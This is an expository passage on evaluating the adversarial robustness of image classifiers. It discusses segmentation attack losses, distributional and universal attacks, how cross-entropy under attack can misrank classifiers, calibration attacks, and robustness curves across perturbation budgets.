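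A weak attack of this kind can produce something close to a false plateau. On an ordinarily trained PSPNet tested on Cityscapes, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 22.1%, 5.3% and 3.9% at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The last doubling of the budget seems to make little difference, as if a few per cent of the pixels were hard to make the model misclassify. Under the masked loss, accuracy at the same budgets was 6.5%, 0.2% and 0.0%.

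No loss was best in every case. TsallisPGD produced the lowest or joint-lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of the 21 combinations of network, data set and budget, but its lead over the masked loss was often less than one point. On the Pascal VOC network at 4/255, the masked loss was slightly worse than plain cross-entropy.

Croce and colleagues had suggested an explanation for such reversals. At small budgets, many misclassified pixels lie close to the decision boundary, so some become correct again if the attack ignores them. At large budgets, most misclassified pixels are far past the boundary, so the attack can safely concentrate on the pixels that are still correct. Matyasko and colleagues' tests with fixed values of q fit this explanation. On the Pascal VOC and ADE20K networks, accuracy was lowest with q at 0.5 for a budget of 4/255, 0 for 8/255 and −1 for 12/255. The Cityscapes network didn't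 follow this pattern.

Since different losses fool different pixels, Croce and colleagues combined three of them in an ensemble called SEA: the Jensen-Shannon loss, the masked loss and a version of the masked loss that divides each pixel's contribution by how common its class is. The last targets mIoU, in which rare classes count as much as common ones. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps whichever of the three perturbations lowers accuracy most on each image. On the Pascal VOC network, it lowered accuracy to 71.7% at 8/255 and 28.1% at 12/255. These results are 5.5 and 25.0 points below Matyasko and colleagues' cross-entropy results for a network with the same design and training, although SEA uses three runs of 300 steps rather than one.

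Part of SEA's strength comes from its search. Each run starts with twice the permitted budget, then reduces it to 1.5 times and finally to the permitted size. Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD, another attack that reweights pixels, but ran both with ordinary PGD at a constant budget. At 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct and CosPGD left 56.6%. When Matyasko and colleagues ran both attacks with APGD and the shrinking budget, those figures fell to 35.9% and 34.6%. Most of CosPGD's apparent weakness therefore came from the optimiser and budget schedule rather than its loss.

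### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every image in a data set. Here the attacker wastes effort on whole images instead of pixels.

The ten-input classifier can illustrate this, since the perturbation that most damages class +1 is the opposite of the one that most damages class −1. Suppose the two inputs with margins of 1 belong to class +1, and the four with margins of 2 and 3 belong to class −1. The four inputs with margins of 20 may belong to either. At ε = 0.31, separate perturbations would cause six errors and leave accuracy at 40%. A universal perturbation has to favour one class:

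| Universal perturbation | Errors | Accuracy | Mean loss | Mean loss, each input capped at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging to class +1 | 2 | 80% | 0.445 | 0.140 |
| Most damaging to class −1 | 4 | 60% | 0.430 | 0.281 |

An exact attack on the mean cross-entropy picks the perturbation that causes two errors, because it pushes both misclassified inputs far past the decision boundary. The attack picks the other perturbation if the loss on each input is replaced with min(loss, β), where β is a fixed limit, here log 2. An input can then add no more than β to the total, however badly it is misclassified.

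Correct predictions have losses below log K, so a cap of log K or more never removes their gradient. A lower cap could remove the gradient for inputs the attack hasn't yet fooled. A cap that is too high has no effect. In this example, a cap of 3 would change nothing because no loss exceeds 2.22.

Capping the loss resembles masking, but a cap above log K leaves some protection against wrong predictions becoming correct again. If a later step brings a capped input's loss below the cap, its gradient returns while the prediction is still wrong, whereas with a mask the gradient returns only after the prediction has become correct.

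In 2017, Metzen and colleagues dealt with the problem in a universal attack on segmentation networks, which tried to make the network assign chosen labels to the pixels. According to Croce and colleagues, the attack stopped optimising pixels that already had the chosen label with confidence above a fixed threshold.

### One budget shared among images

In a distributional attack, each image has its own perturbation but the budget applies to the whole data set. Le and colleagues express the limit with a number p (not a probability here). If d_i is the size of the perturbation on image i, and all images count equally, the attacker must satisfy

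mean of d_i^p ≤ ε^p.

With p = 2, the root mean square of the perturbation sizes can't exceed ε, so the attacker can leave a difficult image alone and perturb easier ones more. As p goes to infinity, the rule becomes the usual one, in which no single perturbation may exceed ε.

To cause as many errors as possible, the attacker should move the inputs closest to the boundary, each just far enough to be misclassified. For the ten-input classifier with p = 2 and ε = 0.2, the squared perturbation sizes can total at most 0.4. Fooling all six inputs with small margins takes 2 × (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 0.28. The remaining 0.12 is far less than the 4 needed to fool one of the others. But Le and colleagues also allow the attacker to perturb only part of an input's weight in the data set, so the attacker can use the remainder to fool 3% of that weight for one more input, and accuracy falls to 39.7%.

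An attacker who maximises the mean cross-entropy with the same budget would spend it differently:

| Inputs (two of each) | Distance to error | Perturbation size for most errors | Perturbation size for highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Margin 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Margin 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The allocation with the highest mean loss, 0.76, leaves accuracy at 60%. The allocation that lowers accuracy to 39.7% has a mean loss of only 0.42. Much of the extra loss comes from pushing the two easiest inputs nearly four times as far as necessary.

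Le and colleagues designed an attack that first looks for nearby errors, then divides the perturbation budget among the images. For each CIFAR-10 image, the search takes up to 16 steps towards each of the three highest-scoring wrong classes, raising that class's logit relative to the true class's, and stops as soon as the prediction is wrong. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last correct point and the first wrong one, and keeps the closest error. A linear program chooses which images to perturb, based on how large a perturbation each error requires.

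They tested the new attack on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network that classifies 84.59% of unaltered images correctly, with p = 2, ε = 8/255 and perturbation sizes measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack lowered accuracy to 25.19%. W-PGD, an existing attack that follows the gradient of a loss, lowered accuracy to 46.71% when they used its perturbations directly.

The two attacks also allocate the budget differently, so the 21.52-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. W-PGD returns one perturbed version of each image, and the direct method uses it at full weight. When Le and colleagues collected W-PGD's results at two budgets, moved the errors closer to the original images and reallocated the budget with their linear program, accuracy fell to 31.42%. These changes account for 15.29 of the 21.52 points, and replacing W-PGD with the nearby-error search accounts for the other 6.23.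 The comparison also doesn't test cross-entropy, because W-PGD uses a variant of the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.

On the same network, reallocation has almost no benefit when every image has its own budget. For each attack with both results available, passing its perturbations through Le and colleagues' method, rather than using them directly, changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The nearby-error search was also no longer the strongest attack, as it left accuracy at 58.54%, 3 points higher than AutoAttack did.

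## Does a higher loss under attack mean a less robust classifier?

If two classifiers face the same attack at the same budget, the one with the higher mean cross-entropy loss is not necessarily less robust, even if both losses are exact. The loss depends partly on the scale of the logits and on how far the attacker has pushed each misclassified example past the decision boundary, neither of which affects robust accuracy at that budget.

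### The scale of the logits

If we divide every logit of the ten-input classifier by 10, its margins shrink to a tenth, and so does L, the most that the margin can fall per unit of budget. The distances to error, m/L, stay the same, so robust accuracy is unchanged at every budget. The mean loss is not:

| ε | Robust accuracy | Loss, original logits | Loss, logits ÷ 10 | Loss, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
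| 0 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.80 | 0.83 | 48.00 |

At ε = 1, dividing the logits by 10 cuts the loss from 4.80 to 0.83, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 48.00. Nearly all of this loss comes from the classifier's six errors, and larger logits make it more confident in them. Without an attack, larger logits reduce the loss, because the classifier gets all ten unaltered inputs right and becomes more confident in those correct predictions.

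A developer could therefore lower a classifier's loss under a strong attack just by shrinking its logits. With two classes, the loss at every budget approaches log 2, or 0.69, as the logits shrink towards zero.

Rescaling each classifier's logits to minimise its loss under attack wouldn't make the comparison fair here. At ε = 1, the ten-input classifier's margins average −0.8. Whenever a two-class classifier's average margin under attack is negative, its loss is lowest in the limit of zero logits, so all such classifiers would tie at 0.69, whatever their accuracy.

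### A lower loss with lower accuracy

Another two-class linear classifier, which we call the uniform classifier, has L = 1 and the same margin, 0.9, on each of ten inputs. Every input has a distance to error of 0.9, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100% for ε below 0.9 and 0% for ε of 0.9 or more.

| ε | Ten-input classifier: accuracy | Loss | Uniform classifier: accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
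| 0.1 | 80% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.84 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 40% | 4.80 | 0% | 0.74 |

At ε = 0.5, the uniform classifier has lower loss and higher accuracy. At ε = 1, its loss is still much lower, but it gets every input wrong, while the ten-input classifier gets four right. Loss and accuracy also give different rankings at ε = 0.1, where the ten-input classifier has the lower loss but already makes two errors.

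Part of the difference at ε = 1 comes from scale. If we multiply the uniform classifier's logits by 10, so that both classifiers have L = 10, its loss rises to 1.31. That is still far below 4.80, so there must be another cause.

The other cause is that the loss depends on errors at smaller budgets too. Once ε passes an input's distance to error d, the attacker can push that input past the boundary by a margin of L(ε − d). The loss on the input is never below this amount, and never more than log 2 above it. (Before ε reaches d, the loss is between 0 and log 2.) Averaging over the inputs gives, for a two-class linear classifier that gets every unaltered input right,

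L·A(ε) ≤ mean loss ≤ L·A(ε) + log 2,

where A(ε) is the area under the error-rate curve between 0 and ε. In other words, the loss at ε roughly measures the error rate added up over all budgets up to ε, multiplied by L.

The ten-input classifier has an error rate of 0.2 between ε = 0.1 and 0.2, 0.4 between 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.6 between 0.3 and 1. The area is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.42 = 0.48, and multiplying by 10 gives 4.8. The uniform classifier has a higher error rate at ε = 1, but its area up to that point is only 0.1 because it makes no errors until ε = 0.9.

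By the same reasoning, if two such classifiers have the same L and one has at least as high a robust accuracy as the other at every budget, its loss can't be higher at any budget. Loss and accuracy can disagree only if the classifiers differ in L or their robustness curves cross, as these two do at ε = 0.9.

### Which losses always give the right order

Le and colleagues ask which loss functions rank classifiers correctly in every possible case. They require that whenever one classifier has a higher worst-case error rate than another, its worst-case average loss is also higher, and the reverse. This must hold for every data set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers. They prove that a loss meets this requirement if and only if it has the form

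loss = b_y + a × (zero-one loss), with a > 0.

Here a is one fixed number, while b_y may differ between true classes y. The attacker changes inputs but not their true labels, so the b_y terms add the same amount to both classifiers' averages and can't affect the ranking. Apart from these terms, the only loss that always works is the zero-one loss multiplied by a constant.

The proof rules out every other loss by building pairs of classifiers that it would rank wrongly. It begins without an attacker and has four steps, which we can illustrate with made-up numbers:

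1. An error must always have a higher loss than a correct prediction for the same true class. Otherwise, on a data set with a single input, a classifier that gets it wrong could have a loss as low as one that gets it right.
2. All correct predictions for a class must have the same loss. Suppose that a confident correct prediction has a loss of 0.01, a hesitant one 0.60 and an error 0.80. A classifier that is wrong on 70% of inputs and confidently right on the rest averages 0.563. One that is hesitantly right on every input averages 0.60, so the loss ranks the perfect classifier lower.
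3. All errors for a class must have the same loss. If correct predictions have a loss of 0, a classifier wrong on 60% of inputs with a loss of 1 each averages 0.6. One wrong on only 40%, with a loss of 9 each, averages 3.6.
4. The difference between an error and a correct prediction must be the same for every class. Suppose an error adds 1 to the loss on a cat and 3 on a dog, in a data set with 60% cats. A classifier that gets every cat wrong averages 0.6 and one that gets every dog wrong averages 1.2, although the second makes fewer errors.

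Cross-entropy fails at the second and third steps, and with three or more classes it fails at the first as well.

To extend the result to attacks, Le and colleagues place the inputs far apart and make each classifier's output constant in a region around each input. If the attacker has a separate budget for each input, it can't move any input out of its region, so the attack doesn't change the outputs and the examples above still work. An attacker with one budget for the whole data set may move a few inputs a long way, but placing the inputs even further apart makes the share of such inputs negligible.

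The problem comes from averaging a loss that can differ between two correct predictions or between two errors. A stronger attack or a better optimiser would not remove it, because the attack has no effect in these examples.

The mean margin loss and mean difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss can therefore also rank classifiers wrongly by accuracy, even though these losses work better than cross-entropy for attacks. The sign of either loss shows whether a single prediction is right, but the average may not show how many are right. At ε = 1, the mean margin loss is 0.8 for the ten-input classifier and 0.1 for the uniform one, so the more accurate classifier again has the higher loss. A few very confident correct predictions can also make the mean margin loss arbitrarily low, however many errors there are.

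### How wrong can the order be?

Le and colleagues' other theorem shows that cross-entropy can severely misrank classifiers. For any positive budget, they construct a data set and two classifiers, one with a robust error rate of zero and the other with a rate as close to 100% as desired, where the second has the lower adversarial loss. Failing the requirement would not by itself establish this, because the requirement covers every imaginable case and a loss could fail it by slightly misranking nearly equal classifiers.

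The theorem applies to any loss that meets two conditions for at least one class. Some correct predictions must have a lower loss than every error, and the losses of correct predictions must reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the lowest loss of an error. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because the losses of correct predictions range from just above 0 to just below log K, where K is the number of classes, and the losses of errors start at log 2. The margin loss and DLR also meet them, as do the logistic, exponential and hinge losses used in two-class problems.

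For the usual per-input budget, the construction needs only two inputs on a line, one at position 0, with 99% of the weight in the data set, and one at 3ε. A "brittle" classifier is right with near certainty everywhere except at position ε, where it is wrong by a margin of 0.001. A "hesitant" classifier is right everywhere, but by a margin of only 0.01.

An attacker with a budget of ε can move the first input to the brittle classifier's weak point. The other input is 2ε from that point, so the attacker can't move it there. With two classes, the brittle classifier has a robust accuracy of 1% and an adversarial loss of 0.687, while the hesitant classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.688.

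These losses are nearly equal, but the gap can be larger with more classes. With ten classes, the hesitant classifier could give the true class a probability just above 0.1 and spread the rest evenly, for a loss of about 2.30. The brittle classifier's errors could still have losses of about 0.69 each, so its loss would be less than a third of the hesitant classifier's even though it gets almost every example wrong.

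The brittle classifier, with its single bad point, is unlike any network that people would train. It is enough to prove the theorem because the theorem allows any function from inputs to scores. The theorem therefore does not show how often cross-entropy misranks the classifiers people compare.

#### What a low loss guarantees

There is a limit to these reversals. Every error has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, so

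robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (adversarial loss / log 2).

A classifier with an exact adversarial loss of 0.10 has a robust accuracy of at least 85.6%. It is certainly more robust than any classifier whose accuracy falls below 85.6% under an attack with the same budget. For the brittle classifier, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.9%, close to its true accuracy of 1%.

A sufficiently low mean loss under attack is evidence of robustness, but a high one doesn't show that the classifier makes many errors. One error among a thousand inputs can raise the mean loss to any level if the classifier is confident enough in it. A mean loss above log K, for K classes, proves only that at least one prediction is wrong. A high loss may come from many errors, a few very confident ones or large logits.

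In practice even the guarantee is hard to use, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

### Reversals among trained networks

Le and colleagues also looked for disagreements between trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared the 18-layer network from their attack experiments with eight others. For each network, they collected candidate perturbations using the nearby-error search described in the previous section. From the same candidates, they chose the combination that caused the most errors and, separately, the combination with the highest mean cross-entropy.

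One of the eight networks had both higher accuracy and higher loss than the 18-layer network, whether each image had its own perturbation budget or all the images shared one under either of two rules. The attack was much stronger under the rule that limited the average perturbation size. It reduced the 18-layer network's accuracy to 12.89%, compared with 25.19% when the limit applied to the root mean square of the sizes, as in the previous section.

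The measured values do disagree, on an ordinary test set and with networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. They are weaker evidence about the exact adversarial losses, because the search targets the nearest errors and its candidates therefore lie close to the decision boundary. An attack that used the full budget to raise the loss would probably find much higher values, and might rank the networks differently.

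They also produced more extreme reversals, in which the network with the lower loss had an error rate of 100% and the other had 0%. For each pair, the data set was a single unaltered CIFAR-10 image. They chose an image that one network misclassified and the other classified correctly at every candidate perturbation. For both networks, the original image also had to have the highest loss among the candidates, so that the best attack was to leave the image unchanged.

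Any such image must have a loss of at least 0.69 on the network that gets it wrong and less than 2.30 on the network that gets it right. These pairs show that trained networks can behave like the theorem's examples on individual images. Because Le and colleagues chose the images to produce this result, we can't use the pairs to estimate how common it is.

#### The Fashion-MNIST comparison

Durgule argues from the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks mentioned in the second section that the mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish strong robustness from weak. The study contrasts their similar final losses under PGD with their very different robust accuracies. But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2:

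| Network | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 0.388 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 0.440 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The accuracies at ε = 0.1 are also similar, so they predict the gap of almost 60 points at ε = 0.2 no better than the loss does. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the loss is the less reliable measure.

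A fair test would use the losses at ε = 0.2. Durgule also recorded the attacks at that budget but presents only the ε = 0.1 results. We can still calculate lower bounds for the missing losses. The network trained at ε = 0.1 gets 91.65% of the test images wrong at ε = 0.2, and each error has a loss of at least log 2, so its mean loss on the full test set must be at least 0.635. That is well above either network's loss at ε = 0.1. For the other network, the lower bound is only 0.220. These bounds don't show which loss is higher, but they are consistent with the loss ranking the two networks correctly.

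The study's preferred measure is instead the number of PGD steps before the first wrong prediction, which it reports separates the two networks clearly. This measure was also taken at ε = 0.1, where the networks still correctly classify about 85% and 89% of the images they got right before the attack, so most images never fail. Finding out whether the timing of the remaining failures predicts accuracy at a larger ε would require testing more than two networks.

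If the study lists the losses in the same order as the networks, the network trained at ε = 0.2 has both a slightly higher loss and a slightly higher accuracy at ε = 0.1, which reverses the expected order. Differences this small could arise because the losses and accuracies come from different sets of images and different numbers of random starts. The ordinarily trained network does fit the expected order, since its loss rose much faster under attack than either of the others and its accuracy was zero.

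Ranking the three networks by loss and by robustness therefore gives the same order for two pairs and a doubtful reversal for the third. Le and colleagues found one clear reversal on a full test set. Neither study measured how often the two rankings agree across a large, representative set of networks. The linear case suggests that agreement should be more common among networks with similar logit scales and clearly different robustness than among networks trained in very different ways.

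### When confidence matters

The loss is still worth measuring because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, while many systems also use the probability itself. For example, a medical system might refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Cross-entropy suits this purpose because a classifier minimises its average loss by reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose the ten-input classifier belongs to a system that accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 90% and passes the rest to a person. The table shows what happens with the original logits and with the logits divided by 10, using the perturbations that lower the margins most:

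| Logits | Accepted without attack | Wrong | Accepted at ε = 1 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Divided by 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions have a robust accuracy of 40% at ε = 1, but the system accepts six wrong predictions with the original logits and none with the smaller ones. Here the difference in loss under attack, 4.80 against 0.83, reflects a difference in harm. The drawback of the smaller logits is that the system would also pass every unaltered input to a person. The higher loss without an attack, 0.41 instead of 0.10, reflects that drawback.

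The advantage disappears if the operator adjusts the threshold. With the smaller logits and a threshold of 55.5%, the system accepts the same predictions as the original at 90%. The scale of the logits matters only to users who interpret the probabilities literally.

Cross-entropy can also exaggerate the harm. If a two-class classifier gets an input wrong with 99% confidence, its loss on that input is 4.6, and at 99.9999% confidence the loss is 13.8. A system that accepts every prediction above 90% confidence would make the same mistake in both cases.

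#### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence without changing any of its predicted labels. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies perturbations that do this. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

The attacks come in four forms:

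- An underconfidence attack reduces the predicted class's lead in probability over the next class.
- An overconfidence attack raises the predicted class's probability towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack makes the classifier underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong.
- A random confidence attack moves each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence between 1/K and 1.

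At each step, the attack tries a perturbation within the budget and keeps it only if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the predicted class stays the same. Obadinma and colleagues built versions of this attack from PGD and from the gradient-free Square Attack.

The cat picture from the first section shows the effect of an underconfidence attack. Changing the original to version A reduces the gap between the probabilities of cat and dog from 0.42 to 0.07. The classifier still predicts cat, so an evaluation that counted only errors would record no damage.

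Obadinma and colleagues measure the damage with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. They prove that a maximum miscalibration attack can raise this error to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes.

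For a classifier with 100 classes and 80% accuracy, this limit is 0.992. The wrong 20% of predictions would have a confidence of 1, contributing 0.20. The correct 80% would have a confidence of 0.01, just enough to keep the correct class ranked first, contributing 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792. Accuracy would still be 80%, but cross-entropy would approach log 100, or 4.61, on the correct predictions and grow without bound on the wrong ones.

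A real attack has a limited budget and usually can't reach this extreme. But when Obadinma and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and a German traffic sign dataset, every form of attack except the overconfidence attack could raise the calibration error to very high values. Existing defences and two that they designed against these attacks still had significant limitations.

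One of their defences, compression scaling, rescales the logits to turn low confidences into high ones. It relies on the assumption that an accurate classifier is usually confident, so attacks harm it mainly by lowering its confidence. It is poorly suited to the plateau in the ten-input example, where the classifier is far too confident in its errors and raising its confidence would increase the loss.

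Their motivation comes partly from studies they cite of how people use such systems. In these studies, people relied more on a model when it reported high confidence, and a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage users' trust and performance. In such a system, a loss that rises while accuracy stays flat can be a sign that the model's confidence has become misleading.

### The same split without an attacker

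Loss can also get worse during training while accuracy improves. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the training loss by enlarging the logits. On new examples, larger logits raise the loss on every error. If training also corrects a few of those errors, accuracy on new examples can rise along with the loss.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that a deep image classifier's cross-entropy on test images rose during part of training while its error rate kept falling. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. This corrects much of the overconfidence without changing any prediction, just as dividing the ten-input classifier's logits by 10 left its accuracy unchanged.

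A more recent example comes from language models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of model trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. An autoregressive model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. The paper reports that rising cross-entropy on validation text, which the model has not trained on, need not mean worse performance on benchmark tests.

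Ni and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on one billion distinct tokens, repeated 96 times, using text of low, medium or high quality. Benchmark results improved substantially with better text, but the medium-quality run had the lowest validation loss. Choosing the training text by loss would therefore have led to the wrong choice. They attribute such mismatches to overconfidence, which can heavily distort cross-entropy.

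They also trained a diffusion model for 480 passes over one billion tokens. It scored about 56% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and about 33% on MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the score depends on whether the right answer ranks above the alternatives, much as image accuracy depends on the sign of the margin.

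The comparison with adversarial attacks holds only partly. On a plateau, the loss and accuracy come from one fixed classifier and the same inputs. Ni and colleagues trained these models on one collection of web text, measured validation loss on another and took accuracy from separate benchmarks. Overconfidence may not explain all of the disagreement between loss and accuracy, because some of it could come from differences between the texts.

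## How should robustness be reported and compared across perturbation sizes?

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget is enough to choose between two classifiers if we know the attacker's budget. The uniform classifier is better against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, although it gets every input wrong from ε = 0.9 onwards, and the ten-input classifier is better if the budget is 1.

Researchers who compare defences usually have no particular attacker in mind, so they use standard budgets to make their results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed budget per norm. The usual budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on 30 models from RobustBench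 and other public sources, using 1,000 images for each. At 8/255, two of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shared first place with 67.8%, and a third scored 66.5%. (These scores come from their own runs, not from the leaderboard.)

Accuracy at one perturbation budget doesn't show how a classifier performs at others. A classifier with 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 could stay at that level until ε = 2 or fall to zero at 0.51, much as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network collapses just above its training budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST changed slope at about the training budget. They suggest that this may be a form of overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary just beyond the budget that researchers will test. They also found that, of 22 robustness papers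 from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for only one budget and only five examined the full range.

### Building a robustness curve

We can draw the whole robustness curve from each input's distance to the nearest error. A minimum-norm attack estimates these distances directly. Carlini and colleagues explain that we can then sort the distances and count how many exceed each perturbation budget, without running the attack again.

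PGD works within a fixed budget, so the obvious way to draw a curve across budgets is to run it once for each one. Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search on the budget for each input, which takes less computation. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used the same method in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* to compare 16 models under 15 attacks.

Suppose an input becomes misclassified at ε = 0.3, and we search for this threshold between 0 and 4. The attack succeeds at 2, 1 and 0.5 but fails at 0.25, so the threshold must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further run halves this range. After ten runs in total, the range is about 0.004 wide. Testing evenly spaced budgets 0.004 apart would take about a thousand runs.

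The search relies on the attack succeeding at every budget above the true distance. If PGD fails at ε = 2 even though errors exist within that budget, the search moves on to larger budgets and overestimates the distance. It therefore makes sense to keep the smallest perturbation that caused an error in any run and to record its actual size, which may be less than the budget.

Minimum-norm attacks adjust the budget as they go. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD into an attack of this kind, called APGD-min. It starts with an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, based on the dual norm of the gradient. The estimate resembles the formula m/L for a linear classifier, with the network's gradient replacing the fixed weights. The attack then shrinks the budget towards the size of the perturbation whenever it finds an error, and enlarges it otherwise. Making an existing error worse doesn't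 help, because only a smaller perturbation counts as an improvement.

Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance, so the measured curve can be too high but never too low.

### When curves cross

Robustness curves can cross, as those of the ten-input and uniform classifiers do at ε = 0.9, so one classifier may be more robust at small budgets and another at large ones. Risse and colleagues found the same thing in small CIFAR-10 networks trained by different methods. The table gives their results as robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm:

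| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a robust loss, which bounds the effect of attacks | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Of the four robust training methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It trails the next method by one point at 8/255, a gap too small to mean much because the original figures have only two decimal places. But it leads the robust loss by 5 points at 1/255, then trails it by 11 points at 4/255 and 19 at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

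Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list, and the other at every budget on the second. The inputs lie on a line, with class 0 on the left and class 1 on the right. Each classifier has a single boundary between the two groups, one close to the left group and the other close to the right. Within the chosen budgets, only inputs in the group nearer a boundary can cross it. Each classifier's curve therefore depends only on the positions of the inputs in its nearer group, so we can shape the two curves separately.

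Dong and colleagues' tests included a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output. Under attacks that used its gradients, it was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. A reader given only the accuracy at 8/255 or the median distance would miss this reversal, because both of these usual single figures favoured the TRADES network. Under an iterated gradient attack, its accuracy at 8/255 was 56.8% against 48.3%, and its median distance was 0.037 against 0.030.

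Whether such a reversal matters depends on what the larger perturbations do to the images. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Risse and colleagues searched each data set for the closest pair of images from different classes, and found ℓ∞ distances of 0.88 in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. They conclude that a classifier must begin to trade accuracy for robustness at about these perturbation sizes.

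Perfect robustness becomes impossible once the perturbation budget reaches half the distance between two images with different labels, because the image midway between them is then within budget of both, and no single label can be right for both. For the closest CIFAR-10 pair, half the distance is about 0.135, so perfect robustness is already impossible at 0.15, where Dong and colleagues report the reversal. For the traffic signs, it is about 0.035, barely above 8/255.

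Scionis and colleagues measured how much the rankings of more recent models change with the budget. Using AutoAttack at ten budgets, they found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. However, they observed only one ℓ∞ pair changing order beyond the standard budget, so many of the ℓ∞ changes probably happen at smaller budgets. Some may also come from small differences between models, which can't be measured reliably with 1,000 images.

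Changing the norm can reorder the models too. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 models by their whole curves, a network by Gowal and colleagues came first of 20 in the ℓ∞ norm but 16th in ℓ2. Another network, trained against ℓ1 attacks, came first in that norm, third in ℓ2 and 16th in ℓ∞.

### Reducing the curve to one number

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance to error. Each of N inputs adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches that input's distance to error, d, so it adds a strip of area d/N. Inputs misclassified before the attack have a distance of zero and add nothing. The total area is therefore the sum of the distances divided by N.

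For the ten-input classifier, this is (2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 2)/10 = 0.92. The four common measures don't agree about which classifier is more robust:

| Measure | Ten-input classifier | Uniform classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy at ε = 1 | 40% | 0% |
| Mean distance | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Median distance | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The mean distance doesn't show how unevenly the ten-input classifier's robustness is spread over its inputs. Four inputs account for 87% of the mean. If their distances were 20 instead of 2, the mean would rise to 8.12, but accuracy at every budget below 2 would stay the same. The digit classifier that always predicts 1 is an extreme case, with an infinite mean distance but an accuracy of only 11.35%.

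The median is less sensitive to a few very large distances, but it can be unstable when a plateau lies near 50% accuracy. If two of the ten-input classifier's distances rose from 0.3 to 2, the median would jump from 0.3 to 2. On a real test set, two nearly identical curves that plateau at 49% and 51% could give very different medians.

The mean distance is also closely related to the adversarial loss. For a two-class linear classifier that gets every unaltered input right, the mean loss is close to L × (ε − mean distance) once ε is well beyond every distance. If two such classifiers have the same L, ranking them by loss at a very large budget therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. Both measures depend mainly on how large the distances are, not on how many inputs are still classified correctly at any particular budget.

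#### The Defense Optimality Index

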